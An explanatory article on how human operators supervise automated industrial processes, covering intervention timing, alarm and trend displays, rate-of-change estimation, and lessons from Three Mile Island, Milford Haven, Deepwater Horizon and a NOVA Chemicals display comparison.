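# Human supervision of automated systems: how monitoring displays affect the timing of intervention

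## What a supervisor of an automated system watches, and when to step in

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In an oil refinery, for example, computers hold temperatures, pressures and flows close to their set values by moving valves and changing pump speeds, while an operator in a central control room watches screens that show how the plant is doing. *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) dates operators' move into this role to the 1970s, when computerised control systems took them away from the equipment and had them oversee it from a distance.

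Drivers of cars with driving automation are now supervisors too. The computer steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road, ready to brake or take the wheel. Cabrall (2019) connects the driver's task with older research on how vigilant people remain while supervising automated processes.

An intervention is any action by the supervisor that changes what the automation is doing, from adjusting a setting to taking over control. Supervisors don't need to intervene during most hours of a shift. When they do, the timing can matter as much as the action itself. For example, closing the right valve ten minutes too late does not save the tank. Supervisors in control rooms know the process mainly through instruments, so when they intervene depends heavily on what the displays show and how early.

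### The steps between a fault and its correction

The operator needs time to detect a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it, and then has to wait for the action to take effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which estimates how often people fail at such tasks, lists what takes up this time in its 2022 manual, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Detection can include walking to an instrument and checking one reading against another. Diagnosis may have to wait until an unstable reading shows a clear trend, or until the crew agrees. Acting may require crossing the site with tools.

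It is easy to overlook the time a system takes to respond after the operator acts. An operator can start to cool a reactor with a few movements of the controls, but the reactor typically takes far longer than that to reach the target temperature and pressure. The NRC counts both periods. So does Sherry (2025), whose slides on measuring interventions add a "machine response time" to the time a person takes to detect and react. One of Sherry's examples is an aircraft whose airspeed sensors freeze intermittently. The readings disagree, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilots have to take control amid streams of error messages, when they are only beginning to detect and diagnose the problem.

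An intervention can work only if there is enough time for it. The NRC measures the time from the start of the event to the point when action would no longer help. Subtracting the delay before a cue reaches the operator gives the time available. If all the steps together take longer than that, skill makes no difference, and in draft guidance for a related method the NRC has its analysts set the probability of failure at 1. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 uses time criteria to determine which safety actions a plant's designers may leave to operators and which must be automatic. A display can shorten the delay before the cue, and a good one can also shorten diagnosis, but neither changes how long a valve takes to close.

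Average times don't show the full risk, because a few crews take much longer than the rest. In a worked example from the NRC manual, the median crew needs 20 minutes and the median time available is 30, but when both times vary by plausible amounts, the crew runs out of time in about 3 cases in 1,000. Using a different but also reasonable probability curve for the time available raises the figure to 25 in 1,000.

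Diagnosis is often the least predictable step. In *Alarm initiated activities*, Stanton describes an operator who is filling a tank and hears an alarm for an overheated pump. The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left the valve closed. These causes need different remedies, but the alarm is the same for all of them. People also don't always act as soon as they notice a fault. Stanton cites experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people looked at a fault many times before acting on it, most probably because they were still busy with an earlier one.

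### Five kinds of display

For example, a tank might normally stay about half full, with liquid flowing out as fast as it flows in. If a valve on the outlet sticks partly shut, the level rises from 50% by 2 percentage points a minute, reaching 60% after five minutes. The alarm limit is 80%, and the tank overflows at 95%.

A current-value display shows only the present reading, such as "60%" for the level in a tank. An operator who does not remember the earlier reading cannot tell whether the level is rising or steady. According to Smallman and Cook, most plant screens still work this way, with live numbers scattered over an engineering diagram of the pipes and vessels. Operators in nuclear plants have worked around this by printing their screens and writing later values on the paper.

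An alarm is a signal given when a measured value crosses a set limit. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes the industry's standard definition, in which an alarm indicates a condition "requiring a timely response". The tank's alarm is silent at 60%. When it sounds, the operator learns that the level has passed 80%, but must still find out how fast it is moving, how much time remains and what has gone wrong. In a serious upset, many values cross their limits together, which can cause an alarm flood, in which so many alarms sound in a short time that the operator cannot deal with each one.

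A trend display shows how a value has changed recently, usually as a line graph. The climb from 50% to 60% is easy to see here. But the operator has to find the right graph among many, allow for the scale of its axes, which can make the same rise look steep or flat, and extend the line by eye to guess when the value will reach the top.

A rate-of-change cue directly shows how fast a value is rising or falling, as a number ("+2 points a minute") or a shape. Smallman and Cook designed one such icon, in which a bar shows how far the value is from normal, a triangle shows its direction, and a bold outline marks a value that is getting worse. The icon shows all this before any alarm colour appears. The operator no longer has to judge the rate by eye but must still work out how much time it leaves.

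A predictive display also does that last calculation. It shows where a value will probably be at some later moment, or when it will reach a limit, such as "overflow in 17.5 minutes". The operator still has to judge whether to believe the forecast, and must also find the cause, since none of the five displays identifies the stuck valve.

Operators who monitor reactively wait for an alarm before diagnosing a problem, while proactive detection means noticing a developing problem before its alarm sounds. Smallman and Cook visited a refinery and a chemical plant in Texas and interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned military systems. In both fields they found reactive monitoring among people who knew the advantages of proactive detection, and they attributed this to the displays. Their evidence comes from interviews and earlier literature. They did not measure how much sooner anyone acted, and they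 had a patent pending on a display icon. They concede that proactive detection depends on watching the right indicators, and that someone who concentrates on the wrong few may detect a problem later than they otherwise would.

### The tank, minute by minute

At 2 points a minute, the level reaches the alarm limit after 15 minutes and the rim after 22.5, so the operator has 7.5 minutes between the alarm and an overflow. Suppose the operator needs 4 minutes to trace the trouble to the valve, and cutting the inflow upstream takes another 5 minutes to work, during which the level keeps rising at the same rate. Even if the operator starts when the alarm sounds and makes no mistakes, the response takes 9 minutes and the tank overflows for 1.5 minutes.

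An operator who notices the rise at 5 minutes has 17.5 minutes left. The same 9 minutes of work end at minute 14, with the level at 78%, so the alarm never sounds. The operator could start as late as minute 13.5, when the level is 77%, and still save the tank. The designers set the alarm at 80%, so an operator who waits for it starts too late.

An intervention is early if the operator acts before the monitored value crosses its alarm limit. It is late if too little time is left for it to work fully, as happens when the operator waits for 80%. It is premature if the operator acts before the evidence supports it, and the action is then wasted or does harm. An early intervention is not necessarily premature. Cutting the inflow at minute 7, after a long steady climb, is early and sensible. Cutting it because of a single reading of 51% is early and premature, and if the reading was a flicker in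 the instrument, the plant has lost production for nothing. An operator can also act prematurely after the alarm, by seizing on the wrong cause. Trying to avoid late intervention can lead to premature intervention, and vice versa, a double bind familiar to air traffic controllers.

The arithmetic of the example fits in one line:

time to limit = (limit − value) / rate

At minute 5, the tank's level is 60 and rising by 2 per minute, so it will reach the alarm threshold in (80 − 60) / 2 = 10 minutes and overflow in (95 − 60) / 2 = 17.5 minutes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) base an automatic warning on this formula in *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm Based on Variation Rates*. They intend it for process variables whose alarms come too late to prevent an accident, as with this tank.

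The formula is reliable only if the value and the rate entered are accurate. In October 2009, a supervisor at the Caribbean Petroleum tank farm in Puerto Rico had to estimate when Tank 409 would be full without a working display. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2015) found that the site's computer could show each tank's level, graph it over time and calculate the fill rate, but was receiving no level data from Tank 409 that night. The transmitters failed so often that operators relied on hourly readings from a gauge on the tank's side. At 10 p.m. the supervisor estimated that the tank would be full at 1 a.m., and the 11 p.m. reading led to the same estimate. Gasoline was pouring from the vents before midnight. The vapour ignited at 12:23 a.m., and the explosion damaged hundreds of homes and businesses. Investigators listed a faulty gauge, a stronger flow from the ship and trouble with the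 tank's floating roof as possible explanations. A faulty gauge would have made the value in the formula wrong, and a stronger flow would have changed the rate. With an hour between readings, the supervisor had little chance of noticing either problem.

### How soon a measured rate can be trusted

If one reading an hour is too few, a reading every 10 seconds might seem to settle the matter at once. It does not, because every reading contains some noise. The surface ripples, the sensor wavers, and two readings taken close together may differ by more than the level has moved. The usual remedy is to fit a straight line through several readings by least squares (the line that makes the squared misses as small as possible) and take its slope as the rate. For evenly spaced readings with independent errors, the standard error of that slope, its typical distance from the true rate, is

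(σ/Δt) · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the typical error of one reading, Δt the time between readings and n their number. Let the noise in the tank's level be 0.5 points. Ten seconds is a sixth of a minute, so σ/Δt is 3 points a minute. With 6 readings the square root is about 0.24 and the error about 0.72 points a minute, more than a third of the rate the operator is trying to measure. With 30 readings it is 0.06. Five times the readings cut the error more than elevenfold, because they add data and also stretch the line over a longer period.

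The effect on a forecast is even larger, because the rate is in the denominator. The last column below shows the time to overflow an operator would calculate if the measured rate were two standard errors too high or too low.

| Readings | Time since the rise began | Error in the rate (points a minute) | Calculated time to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 seconds | 0.72 | 13 to 77 minutes |
| 12 | 1 minute 50 seconds | 0.25 | 17 to 28 minutes |
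| 30 | 4 minutes 50 seconds | 0.06 | 17 to 19 minutes |

A forecast of "13 to 77 minutes" is too wide to be much use. Even when the tank is perfectly steady, chance alone produces an apparent rise of at least 1 point a minute in about 8% of sets of 6 readings. An operator who took a new set of 6 every minute would see such a rise about five times an hour, and would intervene prematurely each time they acted on one.

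The true error is often larger than the formula predicts, because ripples and pump cycles last longer than 10 seconds and one high reading tends to follow another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Trend Determination*, course notes on climate and other geophysical records, illustrates the problem with artificial random series, which contain long stretches of chance variation that a viewer could easily mistake for a trend.

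Early evidence is weak, and the operator can get stronger evidence only by waiting. In the tank example, there is time to wait. After two minutes the rise is eight times its standard error and can hardly be chance, provided the errors are independent. After five minutes the forecast is accurate to within a minute or so. The last useful moment to begin intervening is minute 13.5, so the operator has more than eight minutes after minute 5 in which an intervention is neither premature nor late. An operator who waits for the alarm at minute 15 starts too late. A faster fault can leave no such period. At 5 points a minute, the tank would overflow after 9 minutes, which is exactly how long the diagnosis and remedy take, so any pause to gather evidence would be too long.

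### Moving the alarm limit

An obvious answer is to lower the alarm limit. Tank farms set their limits by working backwards from the time a response takes. The American Petroleum Institute's overfill standard, API 2350, requires a minimum response time. PROCESS Worldwide's *Reducing the Risk of Overfills* describes this as the time to detect the level, trigger an alarm and stop filling. If nobody has calculated a figure for a tank, the default is 15 to 60 minutes, depending on the tank's category, according to the trade site Inspenet. A 15-minute response time would put the alarm in the example at 65%.

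The difficulty is that healthy tanks also reach 65%. Suppose that the highest level in a normal shift averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose too that 9 minutes is only the median time crews need, and that they vary as much as control-room crews do under a rule of thumb in the NRC manual, so that one crew in twenty needs more than 14. The limit then has these consequences:

| Alarm limit | Time left before overflow | Crews too late after a real fault | Normal shifts with a false alarm |
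|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 minutes | 74% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 10 minutes | 35% | 2% |
| 70% | 12.5 minutes | 12% | 16% |
| 65% | 15 minutes | 3% | 50% |
| 60% | 17.5 minutes | 1% | 84% |

The percentages depend on the invented spreads, but whatever the spreads, each step down the table gives fewer late alarms and more false ones. False alarms interrupt operators, and operators who expect an alarm to be false may wait before they act on it. Engineers can reduce false alarms with deadbands, which keep an alarm from switching on and off as a value hovers at its limit, and with delays, which hold the alarm back until the value has stayed over the limit for a set time. *Basic alarm design* (2024), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, covers how to choose both. A one-minute delay would use up one of the 7.5 minutes that the tank's alarm leaves.

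Warnings based on the rate of change involve the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues warn the operator when the calculated time to the alarm falls below a threshold. A longer threshold would give more notice but also more false warnings, so they use past data to set one that keeps false warnings under an acceptable rate. Because a rising trend may reverse before it reaches the limit, they also compare its starting value, rate and duration with the plant's history, and warn only if it looks likely to continue. Unlike a lower alarm limit, this method can distinguish a tank resting at 70% from one passing 70% that will soon reach the rim.

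## Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and Deepwater Horizon: operators who acted too early or too late

In the tank example, a rising level could only mean the tank was filling. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania saw a level rise while their reactor was losing water. They cut back its emergency cooling within minutes, and about half the core melted. By contrast, the crews at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 kept operating for too long after trouble began.

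### A rising level in a draining reactor

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water under such high pressure that the water could not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, connected by a pipe to the reactor's cooling loop, kept the pressure steady. It held water at the bottom and steam at the top. The plant had no gauge for the water in the reactor itself, so operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held. This worked in normal operation because the rest of the loop was always full.

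Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose, and after 3 seconds a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let steam out. The reactor shut down automatically at 8 seconds. The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. The crew concluded that it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve was no longer receiving the electrical signal to open.

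Pressure kept falling. About two minutes into the accident, emergency injection pumps started automatically and began forcing 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The operators saw the pressurizer level rising, and about two and a half minutes after the pumps had started, they shut one down and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident for Jimmy Carter, concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had not reduced the injection, even with the relief valve stuck open.

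The water level in the pressurizer rose because of the leak. Steam escaping through the open valve lowered the pressure at the top of the pressurizer, and the higher pressure in the rest of the loop pushed water up into it. At about five and a half minutes, the pressure had dropped so far that hot water elsewhere in the loop began to boil. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed still more water into the pressurizer. The pressurizer, the only tank with a gauge, was therefore filling up while the system as a whole lost water.

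Engineers later questioned whether the gauge had worked. EG&G Idaho, a contractor, studied the readings for the first 1,000 minutes of the accident and found that the level behaved very similarly in experiments that re-created it. The reading was therefore probably accurate, and the operators misinterpreted it.

The operators at Three Mile Island had been trained to keep the water in the pressurizer at a set level and never to let the plant "go solid", which means filling the pressurizer completely and losing the steam cushion. Without the cushion, a small change in the amount or temperature of the water can cause a large swing in pressure. So when the level rose with the injection pumps running, they took it as a sign of too much water.

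Other instruments contradicted this. Pressure was falling while the water's temperature stayed about constant, a combination that points to a leak. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the crew attributed the heat to that earlier leak. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, where leaking coolant would collect. This alarm was one of many. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two and a half hours behind.

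The crew cut the injection too early, acting on one reading before reconciling it with the others. Waiting would have put pressure control at some risk, but cutting the injection uncovered the core. They were also too late to stop the leak, which they could have done at any time by closing a second valve in line with the stuck one. They closed it at 6:22 a.m., more than two hours after the accident began.

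A better display of the pressurizer level would probably have made matters worse. A trend graph, a rate-of-change cue or a forecast of when the pressurizer would fill with water would have been accurate but encouraged the operators to cut the injection sooner. They needed to see the margin between the water's temperature and its boiling point at the current pressure, which would have fallen to zero. A crew could calculate this margin from two gauges and a table of steam properties, but the control room didn't display it. After the accident, US regulators required plants to install a display that did.

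### 275 alarms in under eleven minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and disrupted several of its units. Staff kept running the cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into petrol and other light products. The outlet valve on one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel. Once it was full, liquid could leave only through the relief system, which led to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and one of its pipes broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded at 1:23 p.m., about five hours after the storm.

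In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Diagnosing the stuck valve in the tank example took 4 minutes. At that pace, one operator would have needed more than 18 hours to diagnose 275 alarms. In practice, people in an alarm flood silence the alarms so they can think, and stop reading them.

Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive criticised both the number of alarms at the refinery and the way it had ranked them. Operators could not readily tell a safety-critical alarm, such as one for liquid building up in the flare system, from a routine one. The investigators recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and limiting the total to what an operator can effectively monitor. They also said a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

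Engineers have since redesigned alarm lists to make important entries easier to find, but the final flood of alarms at Milford Haven began nearly five hours into the upset. For most of that time, the operators' main difficulty was seeing the state of the unit as a whole. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's summary, lists both control-panel graphics that lacked the necessary overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. These are connected because an operator who sees a string of separate disturbances, each on its own screen, will try to correct them one by one, whereas someone who sees that liquid is entering a vessel and none is leaving has a reason to stop the feed.

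For this reason the investigators recommended overview displays summarizing the material entering and leaving each part of the process. This summary works as a rate-of-change cue, because the difference between inflow and outflow is the rate at which the contents grow. It would have to use measured flows, however, because at Milford Haven a display that relied on the valve's indicated position would have repeated the error that misled the operators.

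### Forty minutes of rising pressure

The Deepwater Horizon's crew had finished drilling the Macondo well and were preparing to leave it for another rig to use later. On the evening of 20 April 2010, they were pumping seawater down the drill pipe to push heavy drilling mud out of the riser, the wide pipe between the sea floor and the rig. Until then, the mud's weight had held back the oil and gas below. A cement seal at the bottom of the well was supposed to take over, but it had failed.

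A kick is an unwanted flow of oil or gas into a well. If drillers catch it early, they can close the well with the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the sea floor. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), prepared by lawyers for the national commission on the spill, reconstructs the evening from a data log that reached shore before the rig sank. Its main evidence is the pressure in the drill pipe, which should have fallen steadily as light seawater replaced heavy mud and stayed constant when the pumps were off.

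| Time (p.m.) | What the data showed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Drill pipe pressure stopped falling and began to rise | Kept pumping |
| 9:08 | Pressure up about 100 psi (pounds per square inch) with the pumps running steadily | Stopped the pumps for a planned test |
| 9:08 to 9:14 | Pressure up about another 250 psi with the pumps off | Finished the test and restarted the pumps |
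| 9:27 to 9:30 | About 800 psi in the kill line, a second pipe into the well, against 2,500 in the drill pipe | Stopped the pumps to investigate |
| 9:30 to 9:35 | Drill pipe pressure up about 550 psi with the pumps off | Discussed the readings, then opened a valve at 9:36 to release pressure |
| 9:38 | Pressure up about 600 psi after they closed the valve | Went on investigating |
| 9:40 to 9:43 | Mud overflowed onto the rig floor | Activated part of the blowout preventer at 9:41 |

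The first explosion followed at 9:49, and 11 people died. BP later estimated from modelling that the flow into the well began at 8:52. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out that, on that estimate, the well had been flowing for 48 minutes when mud reached the deck, and the man whose job was to monitor the data had seen nothing wrong.

That man was the mudlogger, Joseph Keith, a contractor who watched the well as a backup for the drilling crew. He had 12 screens, and the driller, Dewey Revette, had two in front of him, one to the side and another for video. An assistant driller normally sat beside Revette with access to the same data. The screens showed live numbers and trend lines for the volume of mud in the rig's tanks, the flows in and out of the well, and the drill pipe pressure. BP's offices in Houston received much of the same data, but nobody there was monitoring it for signs of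 a kick.

The crew's displays showed the trend, but it may not have been easy to see. The investigators judged that the first rise of 100 psi would have looked slight on the screen that showed only trend lines, though probably not in the numbers. When BP presented the same log after the accident, it turned the graph on its side and enlarged it so that audiences could follow. Keith was away from his screens for about 10 minutes around 9 p.m. When he came back, he reviewed the log for the time he had missed and noticed no problem.

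Dividing each rise by its duration gives about 14 psi a minute before 9:08, about 42 in the next six minutes and about 110 after 9:30. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the pumps were running in the first period and off in the other two. But pressure should have been falling in the first period and steady in the others, and a rate-of-change cue would have shown it rising in all three. The cue would have helped only a crew who knew what to expect. The rig had no model that calculated the expected pressures as the work went on, and nobody had given the crew a schedule of pressures with guidance on how large a deviation should worry them.

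Alarms on Deepwater Horizon were little help. On both of the rig's data systems, the driller had to set each alarm limit by hand and reset it as the work changed, and could switch the alarms off. Crews typically set no alarm on the flow in and out of the well, because the pumps stop and start so often that it would sound constantly. A fixed limit also works poorly for drill pipe pressure, which can rise when it should fall and still stay well inside its normal range for a long time.

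The crew's other work hid or removed the evidence that might have backed up the pressure reading. Just before 9 p.m. they emptied a small tank into the return line, which raised the measured outflow just when slower pumping should have lowered it. Moving cranes made the rig sway and the flow readings jump. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps and Keith checked the return line on video. He saw no flow, although the meter showed fluid coming out for about a minute longer than usual. By 9:10 the crew had redirected the returning fluid overboard, so it bypassed the tanks, the gas sensors and one of the two flow meters. At about 9:17 a relief valve blew on one of the pumps, and the driller had to organise a repair.

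At 9:30 the crew noticed the difference between the two pressures, stopped the pumps and watched the drill pipe pressure climb. A colleague who came in thought Revette and his supervisor, Jason Anderson, looked concerned but calm, and Anderson expected the question to take a little longer to resolve. They apparently never made the basic check of looking for flow from the well with the pumps off. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, they would have had plenty of time to close the blowout preventer if they had considered a kick at this point, because the oil and gas had not yet entered the riser.

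The investigators attribute this mainly to what the crew believed. Earlier that day the crew had pressure-tested the well and wrongly decided that it had passed, so a kick no longer seemed a realistic danger. Kicks are also rare at that stage. In a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico, only one had occurred while a crew was abandoning a well. People who think a well is sealed will look for another cause of a strange pressure, such as a blocked pipe or a closed valve, and the crew had already found one closed valve that evening.

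The delay therefore had two parts. From 9:01 to 9:30 nobody acted on the trend, and a more conspicuous display might have shortened those 29 minutes. For the next 11 minutes the crew were looking at the rising pressure, so making it more conspicuous would not have given them new information. It is not unusual for supervisors to wait for a problem to become clearer, and some in steelworks have let faults grow before stepping in, but on the rig the gas came closer to the surface with each minute of waiting.

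### Rules that leave operators out of the first minutes

Nuclear designers guard against hasty action by building plants whose automatic systems must bring an accident under control without operators for a fixed period at the start. The crew can use that time to find out what has happened. Regulators were working on rules requiring this before Three Mile Island.

The German rule sets the period at 30 minutes. Designers may not in principle count on any manual action in that time when they analyse the accidents a plant must be able to withstand. The rule is in the environment ministry's safety requirements for nuclear plants, BMUV's *Sicherheitsanforderungen an Kernkraftwerke* (2012), amended in February 2022. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, but the requirements also apply, where safety makes it necessary, to plants that have lost the right to generate power.

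The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8 from the American Nuclear Society, has moved away from fixed periods. The first version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set out how to determine minimum response times for actions that designers wanted to leave to operators. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes these as simple timing requirements with conservative margins, for use early in a design. The current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time that each manual action requires. The society reaffirmed this version on 4 October 2024.

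The case for such rules rests on how often people fail under stress. In *Item B-17*, a 1982 analysis of whether to impose time criteria on American plants, the NRC assumed that trained operators would get an action wrong about once in 100 attempts in the first, stressful phase of an accident, and about once in 1,000 later, when there was less pressure. It assumed that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000. If those rates are right, automating an early action makes failure 100 times less likely, while automating a later one makes it only 10 times less likely.

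Even so, the expected benefit was small. The NRC attributed 40% of a plant's total risk to operator error, and half of that to the early phase. But it assumed that machines already handled 90% of the early actions and that new rules would automate half of the 10% left to operators. Together with some automation of later actions, this would remove about 3% of the total risk. The cost was $72 million for 143 plants, or about half a million dollars each. The staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

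In 2000 the NRC closed the question without new requirements. Its staff concluded that other changes since 1978 had addressed the concern, including better training, simulators that matched each plant, and symptom-based emergency procedures, which let operators respond to instrument readings such as falling pressure without first identifying the accident. These procedures address the error at Three Mile Island more directly than a waiting period does. The automatic system there started the injection on time, but the operators then overrode it. A rule that no manual action should be needed does not prevent operators from taking one.

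These rules cost money, and they can also delay useful early action. At Three Mile Island, closing the second valve in the first few minutes would have stopped the leak. A crew that did nothing for half an hour would have left the valve open, although the core would have survived with full injection. Waiting does more harm with other faults. If a steam generator tube breaks, radioactive water leaks from the reactor's loop into the steam system, which can vent to the open air, and the release grows until someone isolates the leak. To guard against misuse of its time limits, the American Nuclear Society stated in the 1994 edition of its standard that they were minimum values for plant design, not a basis for deciding how quickly operators should act in procedures or training.

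A waiting period also requires automation that can hold the process steady until the period ends. The tank in the example overflows after 22.5 minutes, so a 30-minute rule would cause a spill unless an automatic valve cut the inflow. Deepwater Horizon had no system that would close the well when the pressure rose, and its crew needed to act sooner.

### What three accidents can prove

All three cases are famous because they ended badly, which limits what anyone can learn from them about displays. Nobody keeps comparable records of shifts on which an operator misread a level without causing harm, or noticed a drifting pressure and corrected it in time. BTW Media describes one such case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977. The pressurizer level rose as pressure fell, and the operators interrupted the emergency injection, as the crew at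 Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. They then closed a second valve, and the core was unharmed. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, which gave them more time. Because the same misreading led to such different outcomes, the damage at Three Mile Island is a poor measure of how misleading the display was.

Hindsight also makes a trend look clearer than it was. A reader of the Deepwater Horizon log knows that the well blew out and can see the whole curve. At 9:01 the crew had only a line that had just changed direction, and the change became clear only over the next seven minutes. From 9:14 to 9:27 the data showed no clear anomaly. The *Chief Counsel's Report* warns that studying the finished log is very different from watching the lines develop. The internal investigator for Transocean, the rig's owner, called the 9:30 readings a confusing signal that took months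 of work to explain. Transocean had an interest in defending its crew, and the investigators did not accept that the readings excused them, but the signal was not obvious if experts needed months to explain it fully.

The accidents show that operators may fail to intervene correctly and in time even when their displays show them where a value is heading. At Three Mile Island, the operators saw the trend and did the wrong thing. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had the trend on their screens for half an hour without responding, then watched it for another 11 minutes without recognising it. Milford Haven shows that more alarms do not always make a plant safer. But none of the three accidents can show how many minutes a different display would have saved, because no second crew faced the same fault with different screens.

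The closest thing to a second trial is a kick that the Macondo well took on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, while the Deepwater Horizon was drilling. Revette, Keith and two other men on duty that day were also on duty on 20 April. In March, the well flowed for about 30 minutes before they found the trends obvious enough to act on. They then recognised the kick, stopped the pumps, checked for flow and closed the well. BP thought this too slow, and told its drilling staff to discuss any change in the indicators, however subtle, and to be prepared for some false alarms. The men had seen more fluid coming out of the well, a slow gain in the tanks and a rise in gas. By 9:10 p.m. on 20 April, they had routed the flow past the equipment that measured most of this, and they believed that the well was sealed. They had the same screens on both days, but in April the screens showed less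 evidence of a kick and the men had less reason to suspect one. It is not possible to tell from the log which of the two made the difference.

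## Ethylene plant operators tested on two display systems

In 2004, NOVA Chemicals compared how operators handled matching faults on two different sets of screens. The company makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics, at Joffre, Alberta, where it had three plants. The two older ones, which opened in 1979 and 1982, had traditional displays. The third opened in 2000 with displays that combined trends, alarms and an overview of the plant. Twenty-one operators volunteered, 10 from one of the older plants and 11 from the new one.

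*Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes both systems. Each screen on the traditional console showed a single window, usually a diagram of part of the plant with live numbers, and operators had to call up graphs when they wanted them. The new console kept four screens on an overview of the operator's whole area, with the alarm list and graphs of key variables. On the screens below, operators could see a process unit, one piece of its equipment and the details of a single instrument side by side. Whenever they selected an instrument, a graph of its recent history appeared next to its controls, so they could judge by eye where the reading was heading. The new console used bright colour only for abnormal conditions.

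The researchers told each operator to monitor the training simulator for their own plant and respond to any upset. They recorded whether operators noticed the problem before the first alarm, how long they took to locate it and how long they took to solve it. Each operator faced nine scenarios, but the published results cover four. Reising (2005) explains in *Incident Avoidance through Proactive Monitoring* that the team looked for faults that developed at a similar speed in both plants and had matching instruments. The four faults were a vacuum problem in the steam turbine for the main gas compressor, a pressure sensor at the compressor's inlet that drifted away from the true value, a safety valve that leaked gas to the flare, and a bypass valve that drifted open.

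### Faster solutions, even without earlier detection

Operators with the new displays noticed the problem before its first alarm in 48% of scenarios, 38 percentage points more than the 10% on the traditional displays. They dealt successfully with 96% of scenarios, against 70%, and took 10.6 minutes on average, against 18.1. Reising gives the percentages for each scenario, which convert into these numbers of operators:

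| Scenario | Noticed before the first alarm: traditional | Noticed before the first alarm: new | Solved: traditional | Solved: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 7 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| 8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| All four | 4 of 40 | 21 of 44 | 28 of 40 | 42 of 44 |

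Of the 21 cases of proactive detection on the new displays, 18 came from scenarios 4 and 7. In scenario 8, nobody with the new displays noticed the fault before its alarm, while two people with the old ones did. The 48% therefore averages very different faults, and a different set of faults could have given a much higher or lower figure.

The time savings were more even, ranging from 6.5 to 9.7 minutes across the four scenarios, so the new-display group solved scenario 8 at least 6.5 minutes faster even though they hadn't noticed it early. In the first of the four scenarios, an alarm led the traditional group to the problem sooner, but they still didn't solve it sooner. Over all the scenarios, the new-display group located the problem about 4 minutes faster and solved it 7.5 minutes faster. They therefore saved roughly 3.5 minutes on diagnosis and correction, which suggests that the displays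 helped after the alarm as well as before it. Saving 7.5 minutes can matter a great deal, since the operator in the tank example had only that long between the alarm and the overflow.

The results don't show exactly when anyone intervened. The simulators logged each change an operator made to a setting, but neither Errington and colleagues nor Reising reports when the first change came. Operators who finished 7.5 minutes sooner probably started sooner too, though some may have started at the same time and chosen a better remedy. There is also no count of false detections. An operator who suspected every wobble in a graph would have scored well on noticing problems before the alarm, but might have intervened prematurely on a real shift, where hours can pass without a fault.

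### Two groups from two plants

The difference in completion time is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used a loose standard, an 80% confidence level, under which a difference counts as significant even if chance alone would produce it one time in five. But the completion time result would meet a much stricter standard, because the test statistic they report corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%.

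It is harder to tell how much of the difference came from the displays. The operators used their own plant's simulator, so neither group had to learn unfamiliar screens. That is a strength of the design, but it also meant that the groups differed in plant and training as well as display. The new plant's operators might have done better on any screen, because NOVA had trained the plant's staff extensively on simulators before it opened. According to the ASM Consortium's *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007), the new plant had also adopted many other recommended operating practices.

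The researchers compared the two groups beforehand and found similar years of experience and similar scores on a test in which operators walked through a routine check of the console. The only significant difference was that members of the traditional group had qualified to run slightly more areas of the plant. A gap in experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison could not rule out differences in training or in how hard each plant was to run.

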